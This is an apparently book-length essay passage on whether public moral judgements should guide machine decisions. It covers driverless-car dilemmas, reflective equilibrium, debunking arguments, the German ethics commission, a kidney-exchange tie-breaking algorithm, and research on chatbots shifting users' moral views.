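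Another candidate premise is that criminals have a weaker claim to protection. If this is true, a car should protect criminals less even if every respondent disagrees, so the survey is unnecessary. The premise is also hard to defend, because courts punish thieves with fines or prison, and hardly anyone thinks their crimes also make it acceptable to run them over.

A more promising premise is that a machine may follow a widespread judgement if it meets certain conditions, for example if people still hold it once they know the relevant facts. The survey then has some influence but doesn't decide everything. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the conditions. This premise is normative too, so no amount of data can prove it. It also only permits following the judgement, and the machine's makers might still have good reasons to do something else.

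### Reflective equilibrium by hand and by computer

Philosophers often use reflective equilibrium to decide when to trust a judgement and when to correct it. In this method, which Rawls proposed, they adjust their principles and judgements in light of each other.

Suppose an engineer believes that every human life counts equally, but also feels that a car should hit a criminal rather than another adult. The two conflict, so she tries changing the principle to "every law-abiding person's life counts equally". She then thinks of a woman who shoplifted at 17, and finds it absurd that a car should value her life less at 40. She could limit the exception to murderers, but she would then have to decide whether it still applies after 20 years in prison, or to someone whose conviction is under appeal. After a few such revisions, she may find it easier to give up her judgement about criminals than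 to keep changing the principle.

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics* (2022), proposed a version of this method for research teams. They took their inspiration from David Marr, who studied vision by describing it precisely enough to program. Their method has five steps:

1. Write a moral principle as an equation or a program.
2. Measure the judgements of representative samples of experts and the public.
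3. Apply the principle to test cases, including unusual cases, real ones and simulations.
4. Compare the results with people's judgements, using measures such as accuracy and bias.
5. Where they conflict, change or abandon either the principle or the judgement, and start again.

For example, an algorithm might give kidneys first to patients in better general health, which many people would find reasonable. But low-income patients tend to have more illnesses, so a simulation could show that the algorithm puts them at a disadvantage. The researchers would then adjust the algorithm and run the simulation again.

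The computer helps most with the third and fourth steps, because a side effect like this may become visible only over thousands of patients. It helps much less with the fifth. Awad and colleagues leave the choice between principle and judgement to "collective reflection and cooperative scientific work". The comparison with vision fails here. If a program mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, anyone can confirm the error by looking at the sign, but there is nothing similar to look at when people's judgements about criminals conflict with a principle of equality.

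### Discounting a judgement because of its cause

When a principle and a judgement conflict, one way to choose between them is to ask where the judgement came from. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) argued that if common moral intuitions are left over from evolution, it is unclear why they should carry any normative weight. He drew on brain-imaging studies by Joshua Greene and colleagues. Greene proposed that emotional processes drive typical duty-based judgements, such as refusing to push the man off the footbridge, and controlled reasoning drives typical consequence-based ones.

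In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) sets out what he considers their best argument. In simplified form, it runs:

1. The emotions behind duty-based judgements respond to whether a harm is "up close and personal".
2. Whether a harm is up close and personal makes no moral difference.
3. So duty-based judgements respond to something morally irrelevant.
4. So duty-based judgements, unlike consequence-based ones, have no normative weight.

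Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Singer supported the second premise by asking why it should matter morally whether a killer used a method as old as humanity or one that depends on modern technology.

Berker doubts the first premise because of a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A trolley is heading for five people seated on a giant turntable. Someone can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but the turntable will hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, although the harm is up close and personal. The real difference between this case and the footbridge case may matter morally. The last step also fails unless consequence-based judgements are free of similar faults, and critics say these judgements ignore the differences between one person's life and another's.

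Berker's main objection is that the brain scans contribute nothing to the argument. The argument would be just as strong without mentioning emotions, because its force comes from the second premise, which is a moral intuition. In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) called the critique thoughtful and gave a first reply, which he described as a work in progress.

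Berker is right about the scans, but evidence about what causes a judgment can still matter. Greene has since given the example of juries in death penalty cases. If researchers discovered that defendants' race affected the verdicts, people would have good reason to distrust those verdicts. The premise that race should make no difference is a moral one, but nearly everyone accepts it, and only research could reveal that race was affecting the verdicts.

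Debunking therefore works best when people already agree that the cause is irrelevant. When there was no traffic signal, participants in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments treated a large person almost as if that person were breaking the law. Hardly anyone would defend body size as evidence of jaywalking, so a carmaker can safely ignore this judgement. The finding about criminals is different because people disagree about whether a criminal past is relevant.

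The footbridge judgement may even have a morally relevant cause. Berker points to another study by Greene and colleagues, in which people who were not certain that the sacrifice would save the five were more likely to reject it. The risk that someone will die for nothing matters on almost any moral theory.

Singer thought that the brain research also undermined reflective equilibrium, which relies on intuitions. Sandberg (2011) defends reflective equilibrium, partly by examining the method Singer prefers. Another reply, which Berker attributes to Folke Tersman, is that people seeking reflective equilibrium can consider the causes of their judgements along with everything else. For example, an engineer who learns that her feeling about criminals came from watching crime dramas can give it less weight.

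### Six conditions for following a judgement

The method and the criticisms of it suggest six conditions that a finding should meet before anyone programs it into a machine. All six are necessary, so a large effect does not make up for an unfair procedure. A condition that nobody has tested counts as unmet, because people other than the machine's makers will bear the risk of a mistake.

*Other researchers have replicated the finding.* In 2008, a company selling tax software could have cited good evidence that showing customers the Ten Commandments before they declared their income would reduce cheating. When 19 laboratories later tested such reminders, they found no effect.

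*It survives information and reflection.* Awad and colleagues note that most people have no idea how painful and inconvenient dialysis is, or how long a patient can live on it. Someone who learned this might change their mind about who needs a kidney most urgently. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank was chosen by participants in 94.0 per cent of comparisons, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission was chosen in 76.8 per cent. Freedman and colleagues say that whoever sets real priorities should be able to get expert advice on the prognosis. If that advice closed the gap, an algorithm should not preserve it.

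Awad and colleagues describe a more ambitious option: programming machines with what the public would believe without ignorance, confusion, bias or excessive emotion. Someone would have to decide which emotions are excessive. Anger at a murderer, for example, might be a bias or a proper response to murder. It is safer to give people the facts and ask them again than to guess what they would say without these flaws.

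*People rarely think of criminal records until a researcher mentions them.* Before collecting any choices between patients, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name facts that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and facts that it ought not to. Only nine said it ought to consider a criminal record, and four said it ought not to. For age, the figures were 80 and 10, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Freedman and colleagues suggest that perhaps 30 people would have approved of using criminal records if asked directly, so the open question underestimates support for using them.

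Asking which facts are relevant also helps to keep out prejudice. Most participants did not accept race as a basis for priority, so the patient descriptions left it out, and the algorithm could not learn a racial preference directly. It could still learn one indirectly if another fact about patients were closely linked to race.

*It concerns what machines should do.* Hidalgo, in *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, describes dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged the same event as the work of a person or a machine. In one, an excavator accidentally dug up a grave. His team fitted a model to the ratings, which can be simplified to:

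wrongness of a machine's act = a × harm

wrongness of a person's act = b × harm × intention

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1, b is 0.2 and digging up the grave counts as 6 units of harm. If it was an accident, and so scores only 1 for intention, a person's act gets 0.2 × 6 × 1 = 1.2 for wrongness and a machine's gets 1 × 6 = 6. If the intention scores 5, both get 6. As Hidalgo puts it, people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. A rule for excusing accidents learned from judgements about human drivers would therefore excuse a self-driving car far more than people do. These experiments measured judgements of acts that had already happened, so researchers also need to ask people directly what a machine ought to do.

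*Those who disagree have had a fair say.* Suppose 70 per cent of people want cars to favour the young, and most people over 70 are in the other 30 per cent. In a simple vote, the people made safer by the rule would outvote the people it might kill. Awad and colleagues point to methods from political philosophy, including deliberative democracy, in which people discuss an issue before they decide. A European Commission expert group formed in 2019 also emphasised public participation in its 20 recommendations on driverless vehicles, according to the Publication Office of the European Union. The people who stand to lose should at least be able to challenge the rule before it comes into force, even if they cannot veto it.

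*The finding's limits are stated.* In the kidney study, the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the patient in remission scored 0.236. Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not mean that saving the first patient is more than four times as important. The scores measure how often people preferred one patient to another, so an engineer who treated them as the value of a life would be misusing them.

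### The German commission and distinctions between victims

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving drew up Germany's rules for driverless cars in 2017. It reached its decisions through argument, without surveying the public. A former constitutional judge chaired the 14-member commission, which included philosophers, lawyers, engineers and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. Daimler, Volkswagen, the automobile club and the federation of consumer organisations each had someone on the commission, but no pedestrians' group did.

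Awad and colleagues cite the commission's ban on considering age as a case where experts and the public disagree, because people in surveys were typically willing to spare the young over the old. The commission relied partly on a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court about the Aviation Security Act. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats them as mere instruments.

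The commission thought that some programming that reduces the number of deaths could still be compatible with this reasoning, because engineers write the software before anybody knows who will be in the accident. If the software lowers the risk for every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest, including the people it later fails to save. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

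Suppose, using invented numbers, that each road user has a 4 in 100,000 chance of being killed in a given year. Software that minimises casualties cuts this to 3 in 100,000 for everyone. A second program also favours the young, which lowers the risk to 2 in 100,000 for people under 40 but raises it to 5 in 100,000 for people over 70. People over 70 would be safer with no program, so the vaccination argument supports only the first program.

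Defenders of the second program could reply that everyone is young before they are old, so the program might reduce each person's risk over a lifetime. This is a serious argument for favouring the young, and it has no equivalent for gender or wealth. But the program would not benefit people already over 70 when it starts.

The commission also acknowledged what it could not settle. It gave human life priority over property, while admitting that damage to property could also kill people, for example if a tanker spilled oil or a city lost power. It kept the rule because the rule was feasible and would prevent the most harm in most cases. When several lives are already in immediate danger, the members thought it reasonable to save as many as possible, but could not reach a consensus and recommended further study. The case of the four older people and the child is arguably one of these cases,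 since the car is bound to hit someone.

On 23 August 2017, the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The commission's work does very well on the condition about stating limits, but less well on the one about giving everyone a fair say.

### A kidney algorithm that uses public opinion to break ties

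Freedman and colleagues gave the public much more influence, but only over one part of the decision. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them can swap donors with other patients. A computer searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets may tie.

To break these ties, the researchers took the three most popular answers from their survey of relevant facts: age, health habits and general health. They turned each into a choice between two descriptions, which gave eight possible patients. Another 289 people then chose between every pair of patients, making 8,092 choices in all. A statistical model gave each patient a score p, so that the probability of someone choosing patient i over patient j is:

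P = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

| | Aged 30 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| One drink a month, otherwise healthy | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| One drink a month, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.024 |
| Five drinks a day, otherwise healthy | 0.103 | 0.011 |
| Five drinks a day, skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.003 |

The drinking took place before the diagnosis. According to the scores, about 60 per cent of people would choose the 30-year-old who drank heavily over the 70-year-old who rarely drank, if both were otherwise healthy (0.103 ÷ 0.173).

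The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then looks only at solutions that achieve this number and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

Suppose Clara has blood type A and her donor has type B. David and Edith both have type B, and their donors have type A. Clara can swap with David or with Edith, and either swap produces two transplants. David is the 30-year-old heavy drinker and Edith is the 70-year-old light drinker. Clara's score counts in both totals, so the choice depends on the other patient's score. David gets the kidney because his score is 0.103 and Edith's is 0.070.

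In another case, the computer can arrange a three-way swap or a two-way swap, and Frank gets a kidney in both. The three-way swap would also help two 70-year-olds with the lowest score, who together add 0.006. The two-way swap would also help a 30-year-old with the highest score, 1. The algorithm chooses the three-way swap because it counts transplants first. If it only added up scores, it would choose the two-way swap, and one fewer person would get a kidney. Freedman and colleagues had never asked participants to choose between different numbers of patients, so they thought it inappropriate to use the scores to make that choice.

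They tested the algorithm in 20 simulations, each covering five years of an exchange. About 61.7 per cent of patients and their donors found a match, with or without the scores. Without the scores, all eight types of patient were matched at about the same rate, but with them the most popular type was matched nearly twice as often as the least popular.

Breaking ties therefore had a larger effect than the term suggests. Nearly all of the scores' effect fell on patients with blood type O or a donor with type AB, who are the hardest to match. An older patient with type O blood already had a poor chance of a match, and their age would reduce it further.

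However, when Freedman and colleagues replaced the exact scores with evenly spaced ones (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) in the same order, the results were almost identical. This is reassuring because people in different places often agree on which option they prefer but not on how strongly they prefer it.

The commission banned distinctions by age and the kidney algorithm relies on them, but the two positions may be consistent. A car that favours the young puts older pedestrians in greater danger, whereas a kidney exchange chooses which of several sick people to help first. A younger recipient may also have more years in which to benefit. But an older patient who keeps losing ties could die waiting, so the difference between the two cases is smaller than it first appears. The obvious alternative is to break ties by lottery. The standard algorithm is not a proper lottery, because the winner of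 a tie depends on technical details of the software.

Freedman and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept and do not recommend using these scores in a real exchange. They recruited online workers as participants, and they want any real version to involve patients, donors and hospital staff. The study shows how to limit the influence of public opinion, but it does not meet the condition about a fair say.

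### Four findings against the six conditions

| Condition | Humans before animals | Save the greater number | Spare the young | Protect criminals less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Survives information and reflection | Probably | Mostly | Unclear | Untested |
| Not due to prejudice or format | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| Concerns machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
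| Fair say for those who disagree | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Limits stated | Yes | Yes, for general programming | No | No |
| **May a car follow it?** | Provisionally | Provisionally, as a general aim | No | No |

Putting humans before animals comes closest to meeting all six conditions. It was among the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, and the German commission reached the same rule by argument. Permission to program the rule is provisional, because much of the survey evidence comes from forced choices and people who give animals more weight have had little chance to object. The rule should also be stricter than the survey responses, so that a car protects every human before an animal, including people whom respondents dislike. More than a third of participants saved a dog rather than a criminal when the car was heading for the criminal.

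Saving the greater number is also a good candidate for programming. It was the only factor in Bigman and Gray's surveys for which equal treatment was not the most common answer, so the forced choice did not create the preference. However, many people object to steering into someone who was out of danger, and the commission's vaccination argument does not cover a rule that singles out such a person. Engineers may therefore aim to reduce casualties in general, but they may not yet program a car to kill one bystander to save two people.

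A preference for sparing the young should not be programmed into a driverless car, because support for it depends on how the question is worded. Between 41 and 77 per cent of answers favoured ignoring age, depending on how researchers described that option. A carmaker could get the answer it wanted by choosing the wording. Using age to break ties in a kidney exchange might still be acceptable if patients of all ages took part in the decision and preferred it to a lottery.

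The finding about criminals replicates as well as any of the others, but it should still not be programmed into a car. Both the original data and the new experiment used pictures and a forced choice, and few people mention criminal records without prompting. The word "criminal" also covers everyone from shoplifters to murderers, and a car cannot identify either. Researchers could fix some of these problems by describing particular crimes and adding an option for equal treatment. But even if most people still chose to hit the criminal, a rule based on that choice would add a risk of death to the sentence a court had imposed, without a hearing.

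### Machines that change the next survey

Permission to program a moral principle into a machine should not be permanent, because the machine may also spread that principle to the people who use it. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots with GPT-4o, one programmed with duty-based principles and the other with utilitarian ones. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them a third time, alone.

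In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act led to a better result overall, and in the other half it did not. Someone who rejects the harm in both halves seems to object to the harm itself, while someone who accepts it only when the result is better seems to be weighing outcomes. Comparing the two halves let the researchers measure duty-based and utilitarian leanings separately.

| Average leaning | Before | After the chatbot | Two weeks later |
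|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based, with the duty-based chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian, with the utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Both changes were about as large as the typical difference between one participant and the average. The participants may have remembered some of their earlier answers, since the dilemmas were the same each time. The chatbots also argued from a single moral theory, which most commercial assistants do not.

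In a second experiment, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or with none, then rated 11 proposed policies, such as compulsory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The duty-based chatbot strengthened people's duty-based leanings, and people with stronger duty-based leanings were less willing to vote for all 11 policies. Stronger utilitarian leanings were not clearly linked to people's views of the policies. The link between leanings and votes is a correlation, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the chatbots changed people's leanings.

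These experiments complicate the condition about reflection. Both groups in the first experiment thought at length about 20 dilemmas, and they ended up leaning in opposite directions. A judgement may survive a long discussion only because the discussion was one-sided. Researchers who test whether a judgement survives reflection should therefore present the best arguments on each side.

The larger problem is that machines could change the opinions used to justify their programming. Suppose 55 per cent of people accept a principle, and a company builds it into an assistant that everyone uses. If the assistant persuades one in ten of the remaining dissenters each year, acceptance will reach 73 per cent after five years (1 − 0.45 × 0.9⁵). A new survey would then seem to support the company's choice, although the assistant would have caused most of the increase.

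To detect this, researchers can survey people before the launch, then give the assistant to some people at random before others and compare the two groups. They have to do this early, because once everybody uses the assistant, there will be no one left to compare them with.
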